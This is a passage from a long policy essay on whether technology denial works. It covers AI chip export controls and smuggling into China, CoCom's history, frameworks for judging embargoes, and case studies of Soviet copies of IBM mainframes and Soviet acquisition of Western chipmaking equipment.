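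### Smuggling and home production

The main objection to relying on hardware controls is that rivals smuggle the equipment and, in time, build their own. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) says it is outdated to see American chips as a permanent chokepoint, and cites reports of widespread smuggling, allegedly through Malaysia and Singapore.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling into China in two ways, from cases of chips leaving legitimate suppliers and from the volume that dealers sell inside China. The combined estimate is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, a unit that measures computing power relative to Nvidia's H100 chip. The median, 660,000, is about a third of all China's AI compute. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected.

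Supporters of the controls reply that large quantities are harder to smuggle than samples. A thousand engineers can use one stolen drawing, and one smuggled machine may be enough to study and copy, but each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggled compute is only about 3 percent of the world's AI compute. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) argues that China can still develop competitive models with less compute, but cannot deploy AI as broadly, try as many approaches or support as many companies.

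The controls do more to limit how widely China can use AI than to stop it from building one very capable model. The 3 percent is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American lab, had at the time. RAND also points out that American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. One Chinese developer with all the smuggled chips could therefore probably compete near the frontier, but China would still lack the compute for an AI industry as large as America's.

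Domestic production is slower than smuggling, but it could end dependence on imports. China built nuclear weapons and a satellite despite export controls, which made Robert Trager, a political scientist and one of Sastry's co-authors, skeptical of "grand visions for what export restrictions can do".

The controls may also speed up the effort they are meant to slow. An article in American Affairs argues that without them, Chinese chipmakers would have stayed reluctant to use inferior domestic tools. Anthropic replies that Beijing was subsidizing its chip industry for years before the controls, and cites an analysis in which Huawei makes 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Both could be right, because subsidies gave Chinese toolmakers money and the controls gave them customers, but their products may still be years behind.

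The AI Futures Project expected China to make significant numbers of its own advanced chips by the early 2030s if enforcement stayed mediocre, and by the late 2030s if the United States enforced the controls well and extended them to key components. It conceded that China would be in a strong position if the fastest AI progress came only in the 2030s.

The group's later forecasts don't settle that question. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. China would probably still depend heavily on foreign technology in mid-2028, but mid-2030 is uncomfortably close to the early 2030s, when that dependence might end.

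## The case that neither lever holds for long

A third group doubts that either kind of denial works for long. They think withholding machines or knowledge delays a rival for some time, but the outcome then depends on how capable the rival is and how badly it wants the technology. The nuclear engineer Scott Kemp has argued this about uranium centrifuges, which several countries built largely by themselves.

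### How controls wear out

In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno argue that CoCom weakened because its lists of restricted goods grew, goods got through anyway, and the allies quarreled. They expect today's controls on China to weaken in the same way.

Biden administration officials promised a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. CoCom's founders had similar intentions. But it is hard to say where a list of dual-use technology should stop, and presidents also used controls to punish Soviet conduct, such as the trial of a dissident. Officials had little reason to approve a sale that might later embarrass them. In the 1980s the Pentagon was still insisting on controls on personal computers, which, as The Economist remarked, anyone could buy in a thousand places. Current controls are expanding too.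 Between October 2023 and December 2024 the United States extended chip licensing to 43 more countries and began controlling 24 more types of chipmaking equipment, as well as the fast memory that AI chips need.

A longer list means more licenses to review and more lost sales for allies to resent. Yet Lind and Mastanduno's history suggests that politics mattered at least as much as the length of the list. CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s but leaked badly in the 1970s, when relations with Moscow improved and members sought thousands of exceptions a year. Some of the recent additions also closed loopholes, which should strengthen enforcement.

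Buyers get around today's export controls, as they got around CoCom's. A company on the Entity List, the US government's trade blacklist, can dissolve and reappear under another name. American officials have said that setting up a shell company to buy US technology can take a few days, while uncovering one may take years. In 2023, a Chinese developer could legally rent restricted chips from a cloud provider. Others bought chips that met the rules. DeepSeek used Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026).

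The worst quarrel among the allies came in the early 1980s, when Washington extended its sanctions on the Soviet Union to European companies working on a Soviet pipeline. European governments told the companies to ignore the sanctions, and Margaret Thatcher complained of being "deeply wounded by a friend". Trade with the Soviet bloc then made up at most a tenth of the allies' total. China is now the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, so their governments have more to lose. They also have no equivalent of CoCom for announcing controls together, and Chinese firms have used the delay between an American announcement and the allied rules that followed to stockpile equipment. Still, allies can keep controls they resent for a long time. CoCom survived the pipeline dispute by about a decade, and the Dutch restricted exports of their chipmaking machines under American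 pressure.

Chatham House applies the argument to AI, predicting that a rival will get round "any single point of control". It therefore wants several controls at once, including limits on compute for training, restrictions on who may query a model and at what scale, and checks on cloud customers. This proposal assumes that controls can still do some good.

### Two matrices

In *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes* (2026), Arindam Goswami, an analyst at India's Takshashila Institution, tries to identify when denial will last. Goswami sorts past cases into two matrices, one of which describes the countries imposing the controls.

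| | High cooperation among suppliers | Low cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **High control of the supply chain** | "Iron Gate": nuclear technology | "Fragile Bloc": US supercomputers, denied to India |
| **Low control** | "Paper Wall": biotechnology | "Hollow Threat": encryption in the 1990s |

The other describes the target.

| | Other partners available | Few other partners |
|---|---|---|
| **High research capability at home** | "Resilient Transformer": India's space program | "Determined Innovator": India's nuclear program |
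| **Low capability** | "Dependent Opportunist": Pakistan's nuclear and missile programs | "Vulnerable Dependent": North Korea's chipmaking |

Denial should work best when an Iron Gate faces a Vulnerable Dependent, and only cause delay when it faces a Determined Innovator. After its 1974 nuclear test, India spent decades and a great deal of money learning to make and process its own nuclear fuel, and in 2008 the United States agreed to resume civilian nuclear trade with it. Goswami places China among the Resilient Transformers and expects the chip controls to constrain it severely for three to five years, but forecasts that by 2030 it will make chips good enough for most civilian and military uses. Controls on AI itself count as a Paper Wall, because algorithms and software spread easily.

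The matrices are a useful checklist, but the classifications rest on Goswami's judgment. Goswami gives no rule for telling high cooperation from low, and the paper's threshold for acting, control of 70 percent of world production capacity, is only illustrative. The paper puts the American chip controls under low cooperation in one section and appears to put them under high cooperation in another. The two matrices also overlap, because a target has few other partners when suppliers cooperate. Yet Goswami rates both cooperation against India's space program and India's access to other partners as high, the latter because Russia was willing to help.

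Iraq in the 1980s is the paper's example of complete success. But export controls alone did not stop Iraq's secret weapons program, and Goswami's account of the success includes military intervention, which is a different policy from refusing to supply a program.

### When a program cannot use what it has

Home capability matters in the second matrix partly because of absorptive capacity. Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, defined this as a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. They argued that it depends largely on what the firm already knows. Similarly, students who have mastered algebra find calculus easier, and in one experiment students who knew Pascal learned a second programming language, LISP, much more effectively than beginners did.

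Even if one engineer understands a foreign process, the colleagues who must carry it out need enough background to follow the explanation. Firms acquire that background largely by doing their own research and manufacturing, so a country that has never made a product may gain little from stolen instructions for making it.

This gives historians a rival explanation for slow progress under an embargo, which they can test by looking at goods that nobody withheld. British firms exported chemical equipment to the Soviet Union, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* recounts that plant managers made them rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three counterclockwise turns. Soviet chemical plants remained dependent on Western technology even though they could buy it, so an embargo cannot explain why they lagged. Their managers had production quotas to meet, and trying out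 a new process put the quota at risk.

Absorptive capacity can also make denial more effective. If firms learn by manufacturing, withholding equipment deprives a rival of output and its engineers of practice. Cohen and Levinthal argued that a firm that fails to invest early in a field may never catch up, which suggests that denial does the most damage while a technology is new. But an embargo that pushes a rival to do its own research will raise the rival's absorptive capacity.

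### Does denial create the industry it is meant to prevent?

Critics often claim that an embargo backfires by giving the rival's suppliers a protected market. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the chip controls as "inadvertently catalyzing" a more urgent Chinese push for autonomy. Judging this claim requires an estimate of how fast China's chip industry would have grown without the controls.

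In an invented example, imported tools score 10 and improve by 1 point a year. The rival's own tools score 4 and, under an embargo, improve by 2 points a year. The rival always uses the best tools it can get.

| Year | Embargo | No embargo, home industry gains 1 a year | No embargo, home industry gains 2 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 13 | 13 |
| 6 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 9 | 22 | 19 | 22 |

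If the industry would have gained only 1 point a year without the embargo, the embargo backfires after year 6. If it would have gained 2 points anyway, the embargo deprives the rival of better tools for six years and never backfires. The embargo column is the same in both cases, so growth under an embargo does not show that the embargo caused it. Better evidence would come from comparing controlled products with similar uncontrolled ones, before and after the controls began, and from measuring how good the rival's products became.

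*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to such a comparison. In 2007 the United States restricted exports to China of goods with military uses. A draft of the rule had covered 77 product categories, but officials dropped 18 after a review. Using data through 2013, the paper compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. The first group's imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by 89.5 percent, and other foreign suppliers did not make up the loss. Relative to the second group, its research spending rose by 49 percent and its patent applications by 41 percent.

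Chinese suppliers of the restricted goods more than quadrupled their related patents, though from a tiny base of about 0.02 a year per firm. When the researchers matched firms more closely, the rise in patents was still statistically significant, but the rise in research spending was not. Officials had also chosen which goods to drop partly by their military relevance and whether other countries sold them, so the two groups of goods differed from the start. The study is good evidence that controls can make firms try harder, but it does not show how long the effect lasted or whether the firms ended up with better technology than they would have had with the imports.

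Later controls seem to have had less effect on research. Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, matched publicly traded Chinese companies that the United States blacklisted between 2018 and 2022 with similar companies that were not blacklisted. They found no significant change in research spending. Earlier studies had found that research spending rose as a share of assets, but Hayakawa and Yang point out that this may have happened because assets shrank. Government subsidies to the blacklisted firms rose by about 23 percent. The study follows firms for only about a year after blacklisting, which may be too soon to see an industry emerge.

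Much of China's growth began before the controls. Gregory Allen points out in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* that a 2015 Chinese plan already called for domestic EUV machines before 2030, and that China came to dominate solar cells without any American controls on solar manufacturing equipment. Research spending at eight Chinese toolmakers grew very fast before and after the controls began.

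Allen concedes that the controls gave China a stronger motive to replace foreign equipment. In 2019, before any significant controls applied to the memory chipmaker YMTC, fear of future ones led it and its suppliers to assign more than 800 people to removing American technology from its supply chain. But Allen distinguishes motive from ability, and in 2023 Chinese firms still supplied only about 10 to 15 percent of the chipmaking equipment bought in China.

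There is a similar long-term trend in science. Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, matched scientific phrases in 6.4 million Chinese patents to earlier research papers. The share of matches to papers produced in China rose from 1 percent in 2000 to 26 percent in 2025, while the American share fell from 32 to 17 percent. Among phrases less than ten years old, 46 percent now originate in China and 12 percent in the United States. Chen and Esposito conclude that withholding American science is losing its effect. However, their method measures published knowledge, not production skill. Chinese papers also lead in semiconductors by this measure, yet Chinese chipmakers still depend heavily on foreign machines.

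Together, these studies support a modest version of the backfire claim. Controls give a rival's government and firms more reason to replace imports, and they sometimes respond by doing more research. Nobody has yet shown that this extra effort outweighs the loss of the imports.

### What a delay is worth

Many supporters of denial never expected it to be permanent. Allen argues in a CSIS report that no American policy would persuade China to stop seeking independence in chipmaking equipment, so the United States should make China's effort "as expensive and complicated as possible". Philip Hanson, who wrote a history of Soviet technology imports that Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, concluded that CoCom was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities because it helped to delay them.

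Tech Policy Press's *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that "delays are not the same as strategic success" if the competitor ends up stronger. Lind and Mastanduno add that a rival can be behind and still dangerous.

Both sides could be right about different years. In the invented example, the embargo leaves the rival 3 points worse off in year 3 and, if it backfires, 3 points better off in year 9. A government that expects a war or a decisive advance in AI within three years should want the embargo, while one preparing for a contest lasting decades has more reason to hesitate. The leader also has to make good use of the time the embargo gains.

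Some governments want to delay a rival mainly to have something to trade. In April 2025 the Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, and by August it had allowed them again, reportedly in return for easier access to Chinese minerals. Controls used this way may achieve their purpose within months, but they do little to slow the rival's program.

### Where the three views part

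The three views disagree on four points:

- Whether designs are enough to build from. Bucy's task force stressed teaching, supporters of hardware denial stress materials and machines, and the third group stresses the recipient's absorptive capacity. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that modern weapons are so complex that even a rival with stolen designs struggles to copy them.
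- Whether equipment embargoes hold. Supporters of hardware denial think some can hold for many years. The third group expects smuggling, substitutes and impatient allies to undo most of them.
- Whether knowledge moves without people. The more it spreads through documents, software or independent discovery, the less a state gains by guarding its experts.
- How much a delay is worth. Supporters of either kind of denial think a few years can decide a contest. The third group thinks the rival may use those years to become independent, after which the denier has nothing left to withhold.

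## Do designs let a rival build the machine? Soviet copies of IBM mainframes

From the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies built their own versions of IBM's mainframes, the large computers that governments and businesses used for accounts, stock records and planning. Although the builders had IBM's manuals, much of its software and a few of its machines, they delivered their first two families of computers seven or eight years after IBM delivered the originals.

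### Choosing IBM's design

In the mid-1960s Soviet factories were making or preparing to make more than a dozen kinds of computer, and a program written for one kind would seldom run on another. IBM had dealt with the same problem in 1964 by announcing the System/360, a family of large and small machines that could all run the same programs. Soviet officials wanted such a family too, and called the project to develop it Ryad ("row" or "series").

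In January 1967 a commission under the mathematician Anatoly Dorodnitsyn recommended following the System/360's architecture (the instructions and data formats that programs rely on) so that Soviet users could run IBM's software. Victor Przhijalkovskiy, Ryad's chief designer from 1977 to 1990, writes in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *Historic Review on the ES Computers Family* that the main question in the debate was whether copying made sense under a strict embargo, when Soviet engineers had no steady access to IBM's documents.

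Bulgaria, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Hungary and Poland joined the project in 1968 and 1969, and Romania and Cuba joined later in minor roles. According to the CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computer Program* (1973), the first five joined reluctantly. Most already held licenses to build Western-style computers that could not run Ryad programs. Hungary contributed a small machine, based on a licensed French design, that was not fully compatible with the rest.

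In 1969 Bashir Rameev, a deputy chief designer, proposed switching to computers that ICL in Britain and Siemens in West Germany made under an American license. Those machines were easier to get, and the two companies were willing to help. Their help would have been the kind of teaching that Bucy's task force later ranked highest. Rameev's opponents replied that IBM's system had better software and that the Ryad teams had already done a lot of work on it. In December 1969 senior officials kept the IBM design, and Rameev left the project.

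The Soviet Union may have decided to follow IBM well before December 1969. Holland (1974), in the RAND journal *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, wrote that a senior Soviet academician had leaked the decision around 1964. Production of the first copies began in 1972, three years after the final decision, five after the commission and about eight after the leak.

### Late and underpowered

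The first Ryad computer, the ES-1020 from Minsk, passed its official tests in 1971. Two years later the CIA judged the program at least three years behind schedule. The Soviet government had published no production target, but the agency inferred from officials' remarks a goal of 3,000 to 5,000 machines a year by 1975. The CIA's *Soviet RYAD Computers* (1977) estimated that the whole bloc had made about 1,700 in the five years to 1975, or 10 to 15 percent of what planners expected.

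Even that estimate was probably too high. It gave 1,370 machines for the Soviet Union alone, while a production table Przhijalkovskiy later published lists 1,025 for the Soviet Union and Bulgaria together.

The machines also fell short of their specifications, as the CIA showed by comparing the original goals with what factories delivered.

| Model and main builder | Planned speed (thousand operations a second) | Actual speed | Planned memory (thousand characters) | Typical memory |
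|---|---|---|---|---|
| ES-1010, Hungary | 10 | 5–7 | 64 | 16 |
| ES-1020, Soviet Union and Bulgaria | 20 | 15–17 | 256 | 64 |
| ES-1030, Soviet Union | 100 | 60–70 | 512 | 128 |
| ES-1040, East Germany | 380 | 250–300 | 1,024 | 256 |

All four models had a quarter of the planned memory. One likely reason is that the factories could not make the 0.6-millimeter magnetic rings that designers had specified for storing data. They used 0.8-millimeter rings instead, which needed more power and gave off more heat.

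### What IBM's designs left out

The CIA's *Use of Western Technology in the Ryad Computers of the USSR* (1980), the closest study of the copying itself, concluded that IBM's technical information, both published and proprietary, had helped the Ryad developers more than acquiring and studying IBM machines. This agrees with the Bucy report's low assessment of reverse engineering. CIA analysts had already noted in 1973 that having a computer to inspect might speed up the building of a prototype but did not reduce the work of getting from the laboratory to mass production.

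Taking a machine apart also took a lot of work. East German engineers dismantled, measured and analyzed IBM equipment while developing the ES-1040, and the CIA estimated that the effort took at least 7,000 man-years to reach production prototypes.

The information was most useful for deciding what to build. IBM had already shown that one architecture could serve many kinds of customer, so Soviet planners avoided the risk of investing in a design that might fail. The instruction set was also easy to copy, because a manual describes it completely. Soviet engineers had trouble with the parts of the computer that depended on how IBM made them.

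**Microcode.** Most System/360 machines carried out each instruction as a stored sequence of smaller steps, called microcode. IBM had written its microcode for the speeds of its own circuits. Ryad computers used a different type of circuit that ran at different speeds, which made IBM's microcode "practically useless", in the CIA's words. Some evidence suggests that the Minsk team tried to use it directly and that this caused the failures of the first ES-1020s. Soviet engineers eventually wrote their own microcode to produce the same results as IBM's.

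**Circuits.** The program copied its chips from the 7400 series made by the American company Texas Instruments. The first Soviet circuit diagrams were identical to the American ones, but the factories had trouble producing the chips. One of the transistors tended to saturate, which made it slow to switch off. American manufacturers fixed this by adding gold to exactly the right part of the chip, which required precise production methods. Soviet factories could not do this, so later Soviet versions used an extra transistor instead and ran about as fast as the basic American chips. The CIA's analysts took the change as a sign that Soviet production methods were five to seven years behind.

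The large ES-1050 had circuit boards with twelve layers, while American designers typically used no more than four for a similar load. The CIA suspected that the Soviet designers had believed the many Western articles praising multilayer boards, and had not noticed American engineers losing enthusiasm as too many boards came out faulty. The articles were codified knowledge and described the boards' advantages accurately, but engineers learned about the faults in factories and apparently wrote less about them.

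**Operating systems.** Western experts judged that the bloc took about as long to copy IBM's operating systems, the programs that manage a computer's resources, as IBM had taken to write them. Small differences between the machines caused many small faults, and young programmers found it dull to translate someone else's code. The CIA thought that skill in integrating and testing a large software system was hard to learn by reading. The copy was also hard to use because it kept IBM's English commands, and some operators worked with a dictionary beside them.

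East Germany did much better. Its ES-1040 ran an unmodified IBM operating system, whereas a Hungarian attempt to run an IBM program on an ES-1020 failed. The 7,000 man-years of dismantling and measuring may not explain East Germany's success, because analysts who examined an ES-1040 circuit board for the 1980 study found excellent workmanship and no Western board that it appeared to copy. The East Germans had experience in precise manufacturing, used some Western components and worked closely with West German firms, so their success could support either the know-how view or the hardware view.

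Copying IBM's architecture took years, but once the machines matched, software became easier to take and each stolen or purchased program was more useful. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) says that a Soviet team would need one to four years to reverse engineer a microprocessor, while even a novice could start copying a program at once. Work on the operating systems had been slow because the early Ryad teams were adapting IBM's software to machines that differed from IBM's in many details. By the mid-1980s the Soviet bloc was using most of the system software that IBM had released before 1978.

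### Seven years behind, or fifteen?

The second family, Ryad-2, followed the design of the System/370, which IBM had introduced in 1970. Its main new feature was virtual memory, which lets a program use disk storage as if it were main memory. Engineers finished the first prototypes in 1976, and factories began production in the late 1970s.

In 1980 the CIA estimated that the Soviet bloc had been about seven years behind the West in computing in the mid-1970s, and it expected the gap to grow. Its analysts predicted that in the late 1980s the bloc would be using computers comparable to Western models of the early 1970s, a lag of more than fifteen years.

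Five years later the CIA found little growth so far. Both Ryad families had arrived seven to eight years after their IBM counterparts. But dating each family by its first delivery understates the lag, because one working machine counts the same as a thousand. To account for quantity, quality and value for money, the CIA added about four years, which put ordinary users eleven or twelve years behind.

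Przhijalkovskiy's production table makes it possible to check the forecast. Grouped by family, it shows this many Soviet and Bulgarian machines:

| Period | Ryad-1, after the System/360 | Ryad-2, after the System/370 | Ryad-3 and later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970–75 | 1,025 | 0 | 0 |
| 1976–80 | 4,937 | 258 | 0 |
| 1981–85 | 1,518 | 3,827 | 120 |
| 1986–90 | 0 | 705 | 4,526 |

The forecast was too pessimistic about new machines. By the late 1980s most production had moved to Ryad-3, whose first models dated from 1983 and 1984. The CIA suspected that these were copies of IBM families from the late 1970s, which would again put them about six or seven years behind.

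"Comparable to the early 1970s" was closer to the truth about the computers people actually had. Soviet planners assumed that a mainframe would serve for ten years, and about 57 percent of the machines built from 1981 to 1990 belonged to the two older families. A typical user at the end of the decade therefore probably had a computer modeled on an IBM design from 1970 or before. The phrase is still a little harsh, because some of the later Ryad-2 models had better memory chips than the originals.

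The gap in chips did widen. From 1976 the American company Amdahl and Japan's Fujitsu sold mainframes built from large-scale integrated circuits, with about a hundred logic elements on each chip. A Soviet mainframe with comparable chips, the ES-1087, reached official tests in 1988, according to Przhijalkovskiy. The factory chosen to make it refused, citing a shortage of money and equipment. Engineers tested the last large model, the ES-1181, in Moscow in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union broke up, and only one was built.

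### What the embargo withheld

The embargo kept very little software from the Soviet Union. IBM had supplied much of the information about its programs, which counted as public. The Soviets owned legally exported IBM computers and could take part in SHARE, a users' group whose members exchanged programs. Early in the project, Western governments had approved sales of System/360 machines to Eastern Europe, where Soviet engineers could inspect them. Other American computers were on sale too, and Time's *Soviet Union* reports that the airline Aeroflot bought two from Sperry Univac in 1975 for about $5 million each.

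Soviet agents also secretly obtained some IBM machines in the 1960s. Przhijalkovskiy writes that his colleagues lacked proper documentation and working models of the System/360, which is hard to reconcile with the CIA's account. Perhaps the Soviet Union had the material, but it did not reach the people who needed it. The CIA listed extreme compartmentalization of information in the Soviet Union among the causes of the lag.

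Since the software was available, the embargo cannot explain much of the long struggle to adapt it. The embargo better explains the Soviets' trouble with chips. In 1973 the CIA reported that CoCom had hindered Soviet efforts to buy technology and machinery for making integrated circuits. Much equipment got through anyway, legally or by smuggling, but the Soviets had not managed to buy a complete chip factory. Washington had also recently refused a license for two plants to make magnetic tape and disk packs, together worth nearly $50 million.

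American policy also kept IBM from teaching the Soviets. IBM representatives visited Moscow in 1975 and 1976 to discuss working with the ministry that ran Ryad, but Przhijalkovskiy writes that the company could not get its government's approval. The talks ended in 1979 after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. The Soviets also tried and failed to get a general license for the System/370's virtual memory software.

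The program might well have failed to make good use of such help. In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union bought a turnkey factory from a Japanese company to make plated-wire memory, which keeps its data when the power is off. The sale included enough documentation to build duplicate plants, and the Japanese handed over the factory, in Yerevan, in December 1976. It could in theory produce 120 million bits of memory a year, but in its first 18 months it produced fewer than 8 million, less than 5 percent of capacity. The CIA blamed the poor quality of Soviet metals, not the Japanese equipment. So even a turnkey factory, first in the Bucy ranking, could fail for lack of good materials. The technology was also becoming obsolete, and the Japanese company stopped making plated-wire memory the same year it handed over the factory.

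Some of the program's difficulties were domestic. The armed forces took the best chips first. They also insisted that every Ryad machine withstand the shock of a blast, which made the computers heavier and more expensive, although Przhijalkovskiy says the military bought no more than a fifth of them. Production quotas discouraged computer factories, like chemical plants, from adopting new processes. The System/360's software relied on disk drives, but good bearings and magnetic coatings for them were scarce.

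The embargo probably did delay Ryad by keeping modern chip production out of reach for longer, though any estimate of how many years is guesswork. In 1985 the CIA still expected that a complete factory or detailed production know-how from abroad would narrow a specific gap "at least temporarily". Given what happened with the plated-wire plant, the CIA seems to have been right to include that qualification.

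### Did copying lock in the lag?

Critics of the Ryad decision argue that copying condemned the Soviets to stay behind. The CIA made versions of this argument in two studies. In 1973 its analysts expected Soviet industry to freeze the design while IBM moved on, as IBM was already doing with the System/370. In 1980 they added that the bloc was committed to staying compatible with IBM. It had trained people and written programs for these machines, and would need about seven years to recover the investment. Meanwhile, IBM was moving parts of its operating systems into proprietary microcode, which was harder to obtain than public software.

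A copier cannot start until the original exists, so if each copy takes seven years, the copier will always be about seven years behind. The gap grows only if later generations take longer to copy than earlier ones, so copying alone does not explain a growing gap. For Ryad, the obvious candidate for what slowed the copying is chips.

Compatibility with IBM did not stop other companies from keeping up with it. Amdahl, Fujitsu and Hitachi all built computers compatible with the System/370, and Przhijalkovskiy points out that they made the same choice as the Soviet ministry, only later. Amdahl and Fujitsu used large-scale chips in their mainframes before IBM did. They had some advantages besides chips, since Amdahl's founder, Gene Amdahl, had been the System/360's chief architect and already knew its design.

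In 1974 a Polish team in Wrocław finished the ES-1032, which had the same architecture as the Soviet machines but used chips from Texas Instruments. Its processor, memory and input-output channels fitted into one cabinet, while the Soviet ES-1022 and ES-1033 needed three. It was more than twice as fast as the ES-1022. Przhijalkovskiy concludes that only the quality of the components could explain the difference, though the Poles also broke several of Ryad's design rules by using different circuit boards and a newer kind of memory. Soviet rules forbade foreign components that had no domestic equivalent.

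As a chief designer, Przhijalkovskiy had a motive to blame the chip industry for his computers' faults. But Soviet machines that did not follow IBM support his account, because they depended on the same factories and also lagged behind American computers. The BESM-6, a domestic design from 1968, was about half as fast as the best American computer of its day, according to *A Tale of the Mirror World, Part 2*, a history of Soviet computing. Soviet factories built only 454 of them in 17 years. Its designers' institute went on to develop the Elbrus series, which took nothing from IBM. The CIA did not expect a true Soviet supercomputer before 1985, nine years after the first American one.

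Compatibility did become a handicap in the late 1970s, when designers were planning Ryad-3. They wanted hundreds of types of specialized large-scale chips, each in small numbers, and the electronics industry saw no profit in making them. It offered instead to supply one or a few types of microprocessor, which designers could program to do the work of many different circuits. The Ryad team refused because the resulting machines could not have run IBM's software or their own earlier programs. They built the first Ryad-3 models with older, medium-scale chips and hoped to get large-scale ones for the next models, which never went into production. Przhijalkovskiy admits that this decision "programmed" a growing inferiority into the machines, but says nobody could see another solution.

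So copying probably worsened the lag at that point, though only because the industry would not make the chips that copying required. It is much less clear that the Soviet Union would have done better with its own designs from the start. Goodman and Davis (1978), in their survey of the program, *The Soviet Bloc's Unified System of Computers*, judged the family backward by Western and Japanese standards but of considerable technological, political and economic importance. Soviet and Bulgarian factories eventually built nearly 17,000 of these machines, more than four times as many as the most numerous earlier Soviet series, and users of the machines could share programs.

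## Does an equipment embargo hold? Soviet chipmaking and machine tools

Ryad's designers could copy an instruction set from IBM's manuals, but Soviet factories did not supply enough good chips. CoCom tried to stop those factories from buying Western machinery, so chipmaking is the best Soviet test of an equipment embargo. Thousands of machines got through anyway, and the Pentagon calculated that the Western lead in microelectronics fell by more than half in ten years.

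### What CoCom withheld

Chipmaking has four stages, each requiring different machines: growing a silicon crystal and slicing it into wafers, making masks that carry the circuit pattern, using the masks to form circuits on the wafers, and packaging and testing the chips. CoCom restricted much of the advanced equipment for this work, but for years it did not restrict the main raw material, electronics-grade silicon. The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) reports that the Soviets bought hundreds of tons of it before 1980, mostly from the United States, West Germany and Japan. After Western governments restricted it, the Soviets kept buying it through intermediaries.

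The Soviets also bought chipmaking machines in bulk. In one year of the early 1970s they illegally acquired 30 machines for growing crystals, 99 furnaces for treating wafers and 10 machines for lining up masks. The next year they got another 24 crystal machines and 64 furnaces. By the early 1980s they had acquired more than 2,500 major pieces of equipment, some of which weren't subject to export controls. The CIA reported that the Soviets had equipped Zelenograd, their equivalent of Silicon Valley, "literally from scratch" with Western technology.

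In an April 1982 study, reprinted in the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* (1982), the CIA estimated that the equipment and know-how the Soviets had acquired, "if combined", could supply all the high-quality chips their military needed, or half of the country's total needs. But the Soviets were not good at combining what they acquired.

### Spies, smugglers and willing sellers

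The KGB created Directorate T in 1963 to acquire Western technology. *Hard Then, Harder Now* reports that the directorate had about 1,000 agents in the field worldwide by the early 1980s. The Office of the Secretary of Defense puts the whole directorate at 1,000 people, with nearly 300 officers abroad in a branch called Line X.

These officers collected what Soviet weapons designers requested. The designers sent their requests to the Military Industrial Commission (VPK), which ranked them, set aside money and assigned them to the KGB, military intelligence (the GRU), the trade ministry and other collectors. One request was for an American machine that tested memory chips. Soviet engineers copied its design, which saved them several hundred man-years of work.

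Western governments learned much of this from Vladimir Vetrov, a KGB officer code-named Farewell. Oleson (2024) explains in *Farewell Dossier* that Vetrov's job in Directorate T was to evaluate what Line X sent home, so he could see the whole program. He offered his services to French intelligence in 1980 and later passed documents to a French attaché's wife by swapping shopping baskets with her. President Mitterrand told President Reagan about him in the summer of 1981, according to the account Totten (2008) reposted as *The Farewell Dossier*.

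The VPK mostly wanted single samples to study and copy. A separate program, run by the trade ministry and the intelligence services, bought machines in quantity for production lines, often from commercial smugglers. At one point in the 1970s Werner Bruchhausen, a West German, had more than 60 front companies in Europe and the United States. Another West German, Richard Mueller, had more than 75. In 1983 Mueller tried to send American VAX computers, useful for designing chips, to the Soviet Union by way of South Africa, West Germany and Sweden. Customs officers seized much of the shipment.

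Smugglers usually faced light penalties. CIA deputy director McMahon (1984) complained in his speech *The Justification for Controls* that fines rarely exceeded a few thousand dollars, while the smuggler Bruchhausen had made $18 million in 1982 alone. Some penalties were heavier. In 1985, the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets, Cubans Got Advanced U.S. Technology* reported that a Spanish company had agreed to pay $1 million for illegal exports in a case involving chipmaking equipment.

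Some sellers also supplied know-how. Firms based in the United States and West Germany helped build the most advanced Soviet chip plant, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*, and smugglers sometimes installed, tested and serviced the machines they delivered. The growth of Soviet chipmaking therefore doesn't clearly show what equipment can do without teaching, a form of transfer that Bucy's task force had ranked low.

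McMahon rejected the Bucy view, dismissing as "glib" the idea that Soviet purchases of equipment did not matter so long as the West protected its production technology. The Office of the Secretary of Defense agreed that equipment sold without know-how still had long-term value to the Soviets. Both were arguing for tighter controls, but the scale of Soviet buying supports their view, since the Soviets were unlikely to have kept paying for furnaces they could not run.

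The Soviets paid at least twice the market price for technology they bought illegally, according to intelligence estimates cited in the National Academies' *An Assessment of U.S. National Security Export Controls*, part of the 1987 review. By their own count, they met only about a third of their requests each year. The panel concluded that controls made acquisition slower and more expensive but rarely stopped it.

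### Seventy-five percent of what?

In 1982 McMahon said that about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands had come through intelligence services. This does not mean that spies stole three-quarters of it, or that the embargo failed three times out of four.

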